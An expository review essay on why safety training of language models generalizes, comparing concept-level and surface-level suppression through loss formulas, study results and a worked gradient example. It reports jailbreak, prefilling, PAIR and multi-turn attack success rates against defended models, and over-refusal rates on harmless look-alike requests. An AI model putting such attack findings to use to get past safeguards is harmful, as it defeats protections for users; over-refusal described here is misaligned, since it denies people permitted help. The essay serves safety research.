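# Concept-level and surface-level suppression as explanations of how safety training generalizes

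## What are the two explanations, and what does each predict?

Safety training is the stage of building a language model in which developers make harmful answers less likely. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to continue text from a very large corpus, and instruction tuning, where it learns to follow requests. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety data as much smaller and less varied than the pretraining text, and mostly in English. Many of the harmful requests a model receives in use are therefore unlike anything in its safety data, but it often declines them anyway.

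Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, named this the ripple effect. They trained models against harmful answers to 100 requests and found that harmful answers to 100 other requests became rare too. Their emblem for it is a model that loses its instructions for building a bomb after a penalty on instructions for theft. (The emblem flatters the result a little: both sets of requests came from one benchmark, and the training half already covered many kinds of harm.)

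There are two explanations for why penalizing a model's answers about theft could also suppress its answers about bombs. The concept-level explanation is that the penalty acts on a general representation of harm that theft and bombs share. The surface-level explanation is that the penalty suppresses wording and formatting that the answers share, such as openers and numbered steps. If the concept-level explanation is right, a modest training set could cover harms that nobody thought to list. If the surface-level explanation is right, the training won't protect against harmful answers that are worded differently.

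### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is an answer of $n$ tokens, $y_j$ is its $j$-th token, $y_{<j}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which training adjusts. Training uses the logarithm of this product, which is a sum over tokens, so a penalty on an answer applies to every token in it, including "Here's" and "Step 1" as well as the name of an explosive.

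*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model's computation as a running sum across a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to it. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block transforms what has built up at that position. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. After the last layer, a matrix converts the activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

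Some properties of a text appear to vary along a single direction in the space of activations, so a request's position along that direction measures the property. Researchers mainly use probes and ablations to find and test such representations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as harmfulness, from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In an ablation, researchers remove a direction, a neuron or a set of weights and see which behavior changes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls ablation the gold standard for measuring how much a part of a model influences the output. A third technique, steering, adds a direction to the activations.

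### What each training method raises and lowers

Refusal imitation is supervised fine-tuning on example refusals. With $y^+$ for the refusal and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training set, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

Training minimizes the loss, which raises the probability of the refusal. The loss has no term for the harmful answer, which becomes less likely only because the probabilities at each position sum to one, so a higher probability for "I can't" as the first token leaves less for "Sure". The loss also has no term for what should follow after a response has begun with "Sure".

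A negative-only loss does the reverse. It takes a harmful answer $y^-$ and pushes its probability down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^-)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

This has a well-known defect. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, explain, the loss has no lower bound, so it keeps pushing at answers that are already vanishingly unlikely and can wreck the model in the process. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the usual repair:

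$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage of training, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gradient is that of the plain negative loss, with each example weighted by $2\sigma(\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$. The weight starts at 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-probability of each token in a 100-token answer has fallen by 0.5, the log-ratio is −50 and the weight is about 0.013, so training has nearly stopped lowering the answer's probability.

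Neither negative loss specifies what the model should produce in place of the harmful answer, so unlearning methods add other terms. Zhang and colleagues' Safe Unlearning uses a weighted sum of an NPO-style penalty, a refusal-imitation term and a term that preserves ordinary answers on harmless dialogues. All three terms may contribute to wide transfer after such training. Other unlearning methods act directly on activations instead of probabilities. One of them, RMU, drives the activations of harmful text toward a random vector, but whether those activations encode harm or just familiar phrasing is still an open question.

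Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs, with a preferred answer $y^+$ (here a refusal) and a rejected one $y^-$ (here a harmful answer) to the same request:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

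The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the harmful answer's probability falls faster. How far that probability falls depends a good deal on $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO with a large and a small $\beta$ and found that the small one made harmful answers far less likely, enough that they class DPO with a small $\beta$ as an unlearning method.

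Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The model writes several, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the advantage is the answer's reward minus the average reward of the sampled group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Once the model stops producing an answer, that answer no longer appears in the samples, so training stops lowering its probability.

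DPO, unlearning and reinforcement learning can all include a penalty term that lowers the probability of specific harmful answers. Refusal imitation has no such term. The penalty may matter for transfer in particular. Wang and colleagues separated the two halves of DPO and found that, late in training, the half that lowers probabilities moved the model toward its eventual answers on prompts from a different dataset, but had no clear effect of that kind on prompts like those in training. Their data concerned helpfulness, though, not harm.

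### The two explanations defined

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. Concept-level suppression is a training effect that works through an internal representation of this kind, shared by many sorts of harmful content. The representation must be present for requests about theft, bombs, malware and so on, however they are worded. The drop in harmful answers must also depend on the representation, so that blocking it would bring those answers back.

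Surface-level suppression is a training effect tied to words, phrases or formats in the training prompts and answers. The suppression disappears when those features are absent, even if the harm remains.

Both kinds of suppression would happen inside the model, because everything a model does passes through its activations, including its response to a single word. The explanations differ on whether the relevant activation changes with the harm in the input (concept-level) or with its phrasing (surface-level).

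Zhang and colleagues offer both explanations for their result. They found that activations for harmful answers cluster together, apart from those for harmless answers, which suggests a common representation. They also found that training and test answers shared similar phrases. A training answer about how a minor could buy a handgun includes the step "Use a Fake ID", and a test answer about airport security includes "Use a False ID". But the training also made "Use a Small Bomb" improbable, which shared phrases alone would not easily explain, since that phrase was not in the training answers.

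Each explanation also has a general argument behind it, though neither argument settles much. The surface-level argument draws on evidence, reviewed by Barez and colleagues, that networks learn simple token statistics before more complex structure, so one might expect a penalty to affect frequent phrases first. That evidence comes largely from training from scratch, so it is a weak guide to safety training, which is a short stage at the end. The concept-level argument is that pretraining has already built abstract features by the time safety training begins, and reusing one may change the weights less than learning a list of phrases would.

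### Represented, used, erased

People often conflate three claims about harm: that a model represents it, that safety training acts through that representation, and that training erases the representation. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined harmful requests that a model accepted. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these requests lay near those for harmful requests the model had refused. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they lay near those for harmless requests it had accepted. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation and trains the model to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, which would be unnecessary if representing harm were enough to produce a refusal. A successful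 harm probe is therefore evidence that the model represents harm, but not that it uses this representation when deciding whether to refuse.

The second claim is concept-level suppression itself, and it needs evidence about what training changed. The third claim, that training erased the knowledge, is stronger still. The word "unlearning" suggests it, but the evidence points the other way. Zhang and colleagues asked their two models 100 harmless questions about topics close to the suppressed material, such as how a city's water supply works. One model gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them and the other to 99%. This shows that neighboring knowledge survived, but doesn't show whether the harmful instructions did. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, deleted weights that support harmful answers. The pruned models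 could still identify harmful requests and explain the risks, and a little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. If deleting weights leaves the knowledge in place, a penalty that makes some answers improbable may well leave it too. Concept-level suppression doesn't require erasure in any case, and could work because the model's representation of the concept is intact.

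### Positions in between

A model might have a general concept of harm that only familiar wording activates. Jain and colleagues found something close to this in small models trained on an artificial language, with partial confirmation on Llama models. Safety training made a small change to the weights that separated the activations of safe and unsafe requests into different clusters. The change affected unsafe requests but had little effect on safe ones. Jailbreaks (inputs that get a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer) succeeded because they produced activations much like those of safe requests. On this view, a test with new kinds of harm in plain language would favor the concept-level explanation, a test with disguised wording would favor the surface-level one, and both results would be accurate for the same model.

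Another possibility is that training suppresses a shared style of answer, in which the model agrees immediately and then gives numbered steps. This style can stay the same when all the vocabulary changes, so it isn't a particular word, and a cake recipe has it too, so it isn't harm. But style alone seems insufficient, because the suppression also has to depend on something about the request. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Safe Unlearning reduced the probability of a "Here are some ways" opener to an answer about sabotaging a laboratory from 0.230 to less than one in ten billion. The probability of a nearly identical opener to a question about Japanese business etiquette only fell from 0.934 to 0.928.

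Safety training could generalize by strengthening a general signal to refuse, without acting on a concept of harm. According to Zhao et al.'s summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of harm, while harmfulness directions vary from one category to another. Training that strengthened the common refusal signal would transfer widely, and from the outside it would look very much like concept-level suppression.

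A model may instead have several concepts of harm, some broad and some narrow. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes one internal feature that covers nearly every harm category, and others specific to disinformation, deception or institutional fraud. How far a penalty spreads would then depend on which of these features it affects.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions of the two explanations in their pure forms.

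| Test | Concept-level suppression | Surface-level suppression |
|---|---|---|
| New harm categories | Harmful answers become rarer even where they share no phrases or format with the training answers | They become rarer only where they share phrases or format |
| New wording for a familiar harm | Suppression holds, as long as the model still represents the harm | Suppression weakens as the overlap with training shrinks |
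| Harmless look-alikes, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" | Few extra refusals | Over-refusal, and more of it the closer the resemblance |
| Probes | The harm reading for a new request predicts how much training suppressed the harmful answer | Overlap with the training text predicts this better than the harm reading does |
| Ablation | Removing the shared harm representation brings harmful answers back in many categories at once | Removing it changes little; removing responses to particular phrases brings answers back piecemeal |

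The ablation row concerns the representation through which training suppresses harmful answers, so removing that representation should make the model less safe. Orgad and colleagues instead removed weights that help produce harmful answers, which should make the model safer. If different kinds of harm share those weights, deleting the ones found with malware should also reduce hate speech. That result would be evidence of shared weights that a penalty could act on, but it would not show that any particular penalty does.

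Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones get less attention than jailbreaks, but they can reveal differences between methods that otherwise look the same. Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal on 250 such requests. On Llama-3.1, Safe Unlearning raised it from 4.0% to 29.6%, while Circuit Breaker, which acts on activations, raised it only to 5.2%. The two methods gave broadly similar protection against jailbreaks on unseen harmful requests.

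## Does penalizing harmful answers transfer further than imitating refusals?

In the study that named the ripple effect, penalizing harmful answers protected models far better than training them to imitate refusals. But much of that gap concerned jailbreaks rather than new kinds of harm, and in later work, better forms of imitation have matched or beaten both DPO and reinforcement learning.

### The theft-to-bomb experiment

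Zhang and colleagues randomly split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing attacks on language models, evenly between training and testing. GPT-4o wrote a refusal for each training request, and a Llama model with its safety training undone wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked these by hand. They added 1,000 ordinary dialogues to the training data to preserve general ability and included no jailbreaks.

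They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with five methods: refusal imitation, DPO (with a large and a small $\beta$), RMU, Circuit Breaker and Safe Unlearning. Circuit Breaker changes the activations for harmful text until they no longer point in their original direction. The "no defense" baseline was trained only on the ordinary dialogues, which may have weakened the models' existing safety training.

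The tests included the plain requests, ten handwritten jailbreaks (role-play, for instance), and automated attacks that keep revising a prompt until it works. In one of these, PAIR, another language model does the rewriting. A further attack, prefilling, supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. These are the results for Llama-3.1 on the 100 held-out requests, with over-refusal measured on separate harmless ones:

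| Method | Plain request | Handwritten jailbreaks | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity of harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 25.0% | 67.8% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 1.71 | 4.0% |
| Refusal imitation | 17.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 1.74 | 4.4% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 0% | 24.1% | 48.0% | 12.0% | 2.2 | 8.8% |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 0% | 855,000 | 35.6% |
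| RMU | 0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 0% | 33,700 | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 0% | 1,760,000 | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 15.0% | 0% | 589,000 | 29.6% |

Refusal imitation did better on Mistral, where it cut attack success under handwritten jailbreaks from 74.2% to 27.3%, but Safe Unlearning cut it to 1.7%. The pattern also held on larger models such as Qwen2.5-32B, where attack success was 42.7% with no defense, 22.9% after refusal imitation and 0.2% after Safe Unlearning. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to 7B and 8B models, though a 32B model is still small compared with current frontier models.

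These figures mix two kinds of transfer, to new harms and to jailbroken versions of a request. Results on the training requests help separate them. With handwritten jailbreaks, Mistral after refusal imitation gave harmful answers to 23.2% of the training requests and 27.3% of the held-out ones. For Llama, the figures were 56.0% and 54.3%. Refusal imitation therefore lost little on new requests but failed on jailbreaks, even for requests whose refusals were in its training data. Safe Unlearning also did about equally well on training and held-out requests, with harmful answer rates of 0.1% and 0.8% on Llama, so the penalty's advantage was mostly in resisting jailbreaks.

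This result supports the concept-level explanation less than it seems to. As Zhang and colleagues themselves point out, a jailbreak rewrites the request but leaves the harmful answer much the same. A penalty tied to the wording of answers could therefore still work when the request is rewritten.

### How improbable the harmful answers became

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of $n$ tokens it is

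$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{-1/n}$$

which is one over the geometric average of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 1.71 means the undefended Llama gave each token of a held-out harmful answer a probability of about 0.58 on average. After Safe Unlearning the average was under two in a million.

A perplexity in the hundreds of thousands is worse than guessing uniformly among the tokens in Llama-3.1's vocabulary, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000. A model that had only forgotten how bombs work would do much better, because it could still predict words like "the" and "of", so perplexity this high is a sign of suppression rather than ignorance. However, the same uncensored Llama model wrote both the penalized training answers and the answers used to measure perplexity, so some of the increase could come from suppressing that model's habits of phrasing. The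 attack success rates don't have this problem, since they come from the defended models' own answers.

DPO is sensitive to $\beta$ because its gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. With a large $\beta$, the gradient shrinks after a small change in probabilities, while with a small $\beta$, training continues to change them for much longer. On Llama, the large $\beta$ left perplexity at 2.2 and the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks at 24.1%, while the small $\beta$ raised perplexity to 855,000 and cut the success rate to 0.2%. A comparison between DPO and another method therefore means little unless the reader knows which $\beta$ was used.

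Zhang and colleagues conclude that thorough suppression is essential for resisting jailbreaks. This roughly fits the contrast between the two DPO settings, but not the whole table. RMU had a far lower perplexity than Circuit Breaker and also a lower attack success rate under handwritten jailbreaks. DPO with a large $\beta$ hardly raised the perplexity, yet prefilling attacks succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 88% for refusal imitation. Quite a lot of protection seems to need only a modest change in probabilities, presumably at the few tokens where an answer turns toward compliance or refusal.

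### Was it the penalty?

None of the methods in the experiment used a penalty alone. Safe Unlearning includes the same refusal and preservation terms as refusal imitation, so its lead over refusal imitation comes from adding the penalty. RMU and Circuit Breaker have no refusal term and still transferred widely, which suggests that example refusals aren't necessary for a low attack success rate. But both have a preservation term, which trains the model to treat harmless text differently from harmful text. That contrast could influence how far the penalty's effect transfers.

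Zhang and colleagues tried removing terms from Safe Unlearning. Without the refusal term, both models responded to harmful requests with meaningless repetition. Without the preservation term, Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 6.78 to 3.23. They report these effects on quality but not the effects on attack success, so the ablations don't show which term produced the transfer.

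Another problem with the comparison to refusal imitation is that adding a penalty also adds data. Safe Unlearning trains on 100 harmful answers that refusal imitation doesn't use. Refusal imitation also has no training term for what follows a compliant opening, so its failure against prefilling isn't surprising.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, gave refusal imitation a fairer test. They appended the first few tokens of a harmful answer to the request and trained the model to refuse from there, so it practised stopping partway through an answer. This method still imitates refusals and penalizes nothing. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 harmful requests and tested them on held-out ones.

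On Llama-3-8B, prefilling attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time before training, 21.0% after DPO and 7.1% after this augmented refusal imitation. Adding an NPO penalty to the augmented imitation brought the rate to 5.5%, and giving extra weight to pivotal refusal tokens brought it to 3.4%. Under two automated attacks imitation and DPO were about level, at 14.3% against 13.3% and 13.6% against 13.8%, while the combination of imitation and penalty reached 9.3% and 9.5%. (The researchers optimized these attacks against the original model and reused them on the trained ones, so they are weaker than attacks aimed at each model directly.)

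The penalty helps, but including partial harmful answers in imitation training closes most of the gap on prefilling attacks. Zhao, Cai and colleagues tested DPO with only one value of $\beta$, 0.5, and it might have done better with a smaller one. They suggest that DPO is weak because its push toward the refusal shrinks along with its push away from the harmful answer, so training can stop before the refusal has become likely. In their tests, DPO resembled a penalty alone more than it resembled refusal training, and it mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer.

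None of these methods greatly reduced the success of attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns. On Llama-3-8B, such attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time before training, 51.1% after augmented imitation, 52.1% after DPO and 48.9% after the combination. The rate was 21.3% for a published model trained with Circuit Breaker's method, though its training data was different.

### Do clusters of harmful answers explain the transfer?

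Zhang and colleagues plotted requests in two dimensions, using the original models' last-layer activations at each request's final token. Plain harmful requests formed a cluster, and each jailbreak moved them somewhere else. The proposed explanation is that a model trained to imitate refusals learns to recognize the first cluster and misses the jailbroken requests. Harmful answers had their own cluster in the plot, so a penalty that lowers the probability of some could affect the rest.

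The plot is weak evidence for this. It uses t-SNE, which compresses long vectors into two dimensions by keeping close neighbors together, so the gaps between clusters don't reliably measure distances in the original space. The harmful answers were also replies to harmful questions, and the harmless answers to harmless ones, so the groups differed in topic, and perhaps style, as well as harm. A fairer test would compare, say, burglary instructions with a locksmith's instructions in the same numbered format.

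Even if the clusters do reflect harm, the plot shows the models before safety training, so it can't show that the penalty acted through the clusters. One test would be whether held-out answers closer to the penalized ones lost more probability, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this.

The reported changes in token probabilities somewhat favor the surface-level explanation. In a held-out answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of "criminal" fell by a factor of about 12,000. In the airport answer, the probability of the step about a false ID, which closely resembles a training answer, fell by a factor of about 900,000. The probability of the stock opener to the laboratory answer fell by far more than either. Openers such as "Here's a plan" are the most widely shared feature of harmful answers and have the least to do with harm.

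These are only three hand-picked examples, though, and the opener is a special case because the refusal term lowers it too. A 12,000-fold drop for a word in the middle of an unfamiliar answer is also large, and shared openers don't obviously explain it.

Over-refusal doesn't settle the question either. Circuit Breaker's low rate on Llama shows that broad transfer doesn't require heavy over-refusal. If a penalty spread only by suppressing familiar phrases, the methods with the broadest transfer might be expected to refuse the most harmless look-alikes. The rates also varied by model, and Safe Unlearning's was just 7.2% on Mistral. Circuit Breaker's rate may understate the problem, because the method often produces gibberish in response to harmful requests, and a count of refusals could miss gibberish in response to harmless ones.

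### Where transfer was weak

PAIR remained fairly effective against every method. Zhang and colleagues found that its successes often involved open-ended writing, such as an article arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy. They attribute this to how widely the harmful content varies between answers. Two sampled answers about building a pipe bomb shared materials and steps, while two sampled articles disputing the death toll of the Armenian genocide made largely different arguments.

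After Safe Unlearning, PAIR succeeded on 14% of Llama's training requests and 15% of the held-out ones, so the weakness isn't specific to new requests. Penalizing one harmful essay apparently does little to prevent the model from writing a different one on the same subject. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single broad concept of harm, since both essays should activate it.

The researchers also attacked the Safe Unlearning version of Llama with 240 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of 16 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies. Two further groups of failures stood out:

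- Implicit harms, mostly in the categories for discrimination, hate and child harm. A request to sort profiles by nationality, for example, can produce a biased answer without any explicitly harmful instructions.
- Harms that depend on policy or context, including some requests about privacy, violence and sexual content. Instructions for a chemical sprayer may be for a farm or for an attack.

Surface-level suppression would predict some of this, because biased rankings and persuasive essays don't look like numbered instructions for a crime. Concept-level suppression would predict it too if the model had several narrower concepts of harm. It is also possible that the model doesn't represent the policy-dependent requests as harmful, in which case neither explanation would predict suppression.

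### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Reinforcement learning rewards good answers as well as penalizing bad ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. Most recent comparisons involve reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) used the same prompts, STAR-1, to train models by imitation and by reinforcement learning. On AIR-Bench, scored by the share of harmful requests refused, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.26 to 0.59 with imitation and to 0.66 with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.40 to 0.51 and 0.58, respectively. On a second benchmark, AttaQ, the two methods were nearly tied. The choice of imitation data mattered more than the choice of method. Imitating a different dataset, SafeChain, left the distilled model's AIR-Bench score at 0.25. Jia and colleagues didn't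 test targeted jailbreaks, where the penalty had its largest advantage in the theft-to-bomb study.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, tested both imitation and reinforcement learning against jailbreaks. They started from the same lightly fine-tuned 1.5B model and matched prompts and computation across methods. For each prompt, imitation used eight reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and reinforcement learning sampled eight answers from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance between resisting four kinds of attack and answering harmless requests, but it needed harmless prompts in the training mix. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, the model's reasoning collapsed and it began refusing harmless requests too.

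The gap between the two methods can also be tiny. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for refusing harmful requests and penalized them for refusing harmless ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, PAIR attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time after refusal imitation and 4.6% after reinforcement learning. On Qwen2.5-7B, they succeeded 0.19% of the time after either method. Reinforcement learning still gave higher accuracy on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, at 93.1% against 87.3%. The *AlphaAlign* models also used a prompt template that told them to assess safety before answering, so the training method may not explain all of the improvement.

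The most recent of these comparisons gives a mixed ranking. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with several forms of imitation, including direct refusal and the method from *ThinkSafe* (2026), which fine-tunes a model on safe answers it generated itself. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that received a harmful answer.

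| Model | Before training | Direct refusal | Self-generated safe answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 33.1% | 9.6% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 24.4% | 9.1% | 27.7% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% | 52.3% | 40.2% | 31.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% | 32.4% | 27.1% | 18.8% |

GRPO won on the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but lost badly to imitation of self-generated answers on Qwen3. On Qwen3-8B it also lost to direct refusal, although direct refusal led that model to refuse 37.6% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. DPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the same model, at 31.9%.

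Chen and colleagues trace GRPO's trouble to how it computes advantages. If all the sampled answers to a request are equally harmful, they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that request. With $G$ samples and a probability $p$ that any one of them is safe, the chance of getting a mixture is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For a request that the model answers safely 2% of the time, eight samples contain both safe and harmful answers only about 15% of the time, so the penalty usually disappears on the requests where the model is most reliably harmful. In one ablation on Qwen3-8B, adding imitation of safe reference answers raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7%. The vanishing penalty doesn't fully explain the table, because the distilled models started out more harmful than Qwen3, yet GRPO still worked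 better on them.

### When preference training does nothing

Penalizing harmful answers can also fail outright. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which documents a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three attempts at DPO, none of which stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly by DPO's measure but refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. This can happen because DPO measures improvement relative to the reference model. If a refusal starts out far less likely than a harmful answer, training can raise its relative likelihood enough to make the loss low while the harmful answer remains more likely.

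Adding DPO after imitation does not reliably help either. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning and reports direct measurements for four models. The refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 92.8% to 96.2% on one model and fell on the other three. Imitation can also improve when the target answers are better. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trained models on answers written from the standpoint of a safe role, and on most base models this transferred further to unfamiliar safety tests than standard fine-tuning did.

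Penalizing harmful answers beat plain refusal imitation in most of these experiments, often by a lot when jailbreaks were involved. But penalties didn't consistently beat imitation that included partial harmful answers or the model's own safe answers, so they don't have a general advantage over imitation. The best results in both Zhao, Cai and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments came from combining penalties with imitation.

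Some of the variation between models may come from pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model trained on different data late in pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, they refused harmful requests at similar rates. The same DPO training then made their refusal rates diverge, and the version with safety-related data in its late pretraining refused most consistently. The effect of a penalty evidently depends on what the model had already learned. This fits the idea that safety training reuses existing features, but it doesn't show whether those features track harm or phrasing.

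## How can lowering the probability of one answer lower that of another?

All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so a training step that makes one answer less likely also changes the probability of others. For a single token, a short calculation gives the size and direction of the change. A penalized word becomes less likely in most other contexts too, whether or not the model has any concept of harm. A word that never appeared in the penalized answers usually becomes less likely only if the model represents it as similar to a penalized word. The exception is the squeezing effect, in which a penalty lowers the probability of unlikely words of every kind.

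### One penalty step

Let $h$ be the last-layer activation in some context. Each token $k$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, and its score is $w_k \cdot h + b_k$. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p$.

Now suppose training penalizes token $y$ in this context. A step of size $\eta$ changes each weight by $-\eta$ times the derivative of $\log p(y \mid h)$. Take some token $y'$ in another context, with activation $h'$ and probabilities $p'$. For a small step, its log-probability changes by

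$$\Delta \log p(y' \mid h') \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid h) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p(y' \mid h')$$

Lowering the probability of $y$ also lowers that of $y'$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

The inner product is a sum over weights, so the output layer and the earlier layers make separate contributions. With respect to the output vectors, the gradient of $\log p(y \mid h)$ is $(e_y - p)h^\top$, where $e_y$ is a list with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The output layer therefore contributes

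$$\Delta_{\text{output}} = -\eta\,(h \cdot h')\,(e_y - p)\cdot(e_{y'} - p')$$

The factor $h \cdot h'$ measures how similar the contexts are. The last factor compares the tokens only by their identity and probabilities, so it doesn't depend on what they mean.

If $y'$ is the same token as $y$, the last factor is at least $(1-p_y)(1-p'_y)$, which is never negative. The token then becomes less likely in any context where $h \cdot h'$ is positive. This condition is easy to meet. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that over 99% of the inner products between activations for different answers were positive in Llama-3-8B, on a standard preference dataset. (They compared answers to the same prompt, so the share could be lower for unrelated prompts.)

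The earlier layers matter because they produce $h$. The gradient of $\log p(y \mid h)$ with respect to $h$ is $w_y - \bar w$, where $\bar w = \sum_k p_k w_k$ is the average output vector, weighted by probability. Their contribution is

$$\Delta_{\text{earlier}} = -\eta\,\kappa\,(w_y - \bar w)\cdot(w_{y'} - \bar w')$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how much a change to the earlier weights that moves $h$ also moves $h'$. In a real network this is a matrix, so a single number is a simplification. If the two contexts are the same and training adjusts $h$ directly, $\kappa$ is 1. The last factor is now the overlap between the two tokens' output vectors, after subtracting the average from each. Output vectors tend to encode meaning, so similarity of meaning can affect this factor.

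*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives both contributions but uses only the output-layer one in its measurements, because the other takes much more computation. This shortcut is reasonable for Ren's purpose of improving training on mathematics, but both contributions matter when the question is whether a penalty acts through a concept.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. A model has four possible next tokens, "fake", "bomb", "sorry" and "tea", and the first coordinate of each output vector represents harm. The biases are fixed at values that produce the probabilities in the table. There is one context, with $|h| = 1$, and both parts of the network use the same step size. Training penalizes "fake". The last three columns give the change in each token's log-probability.

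| Token | Probability | Output vector | Output layer | Earlier layers | Earlier layers, harm coordinate set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fake | 0.4 | (2, 1) | −0.54η | −3.73η | −0.49η |
| bomb | 0.1 | (2, −1) | +0.16η | −2.33η | +0.91η |
| sorry | 0.4 | (−2, 0) | +0.46η | +4.17η | +0.21η |
| tea | 0.1 | (0, 0) | +0.16η | +0.57η | +0.21η |

For "bomb", the last factor in the output-layer formula is $-0.4 - 0.1 + 0.34 = -0.16$, where 0.34 is the sum of the squared probabilities. The minus sign in front makes this a rise of 0.16η. "Tea" rises by the same amount because it has the same probability, and nothing else in the formula differs between the two.

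In the earlier layers, the average output vector is (0.2, 0.3). Relative to this average, "fake" is (1.8, 0.7) and "bomb" is (1.8, −1.3). Their inner product is $3.24 - 0.91 = 2.33$, so "bomb" falls by 2.33η, which is much larger than the rise from the output layer. The whole fall comes from the harm coordinate. If we set that coordinate to zero for every token and readjust the biases to keep the probabilities the same, "bomb" rises by 0.91η instead.

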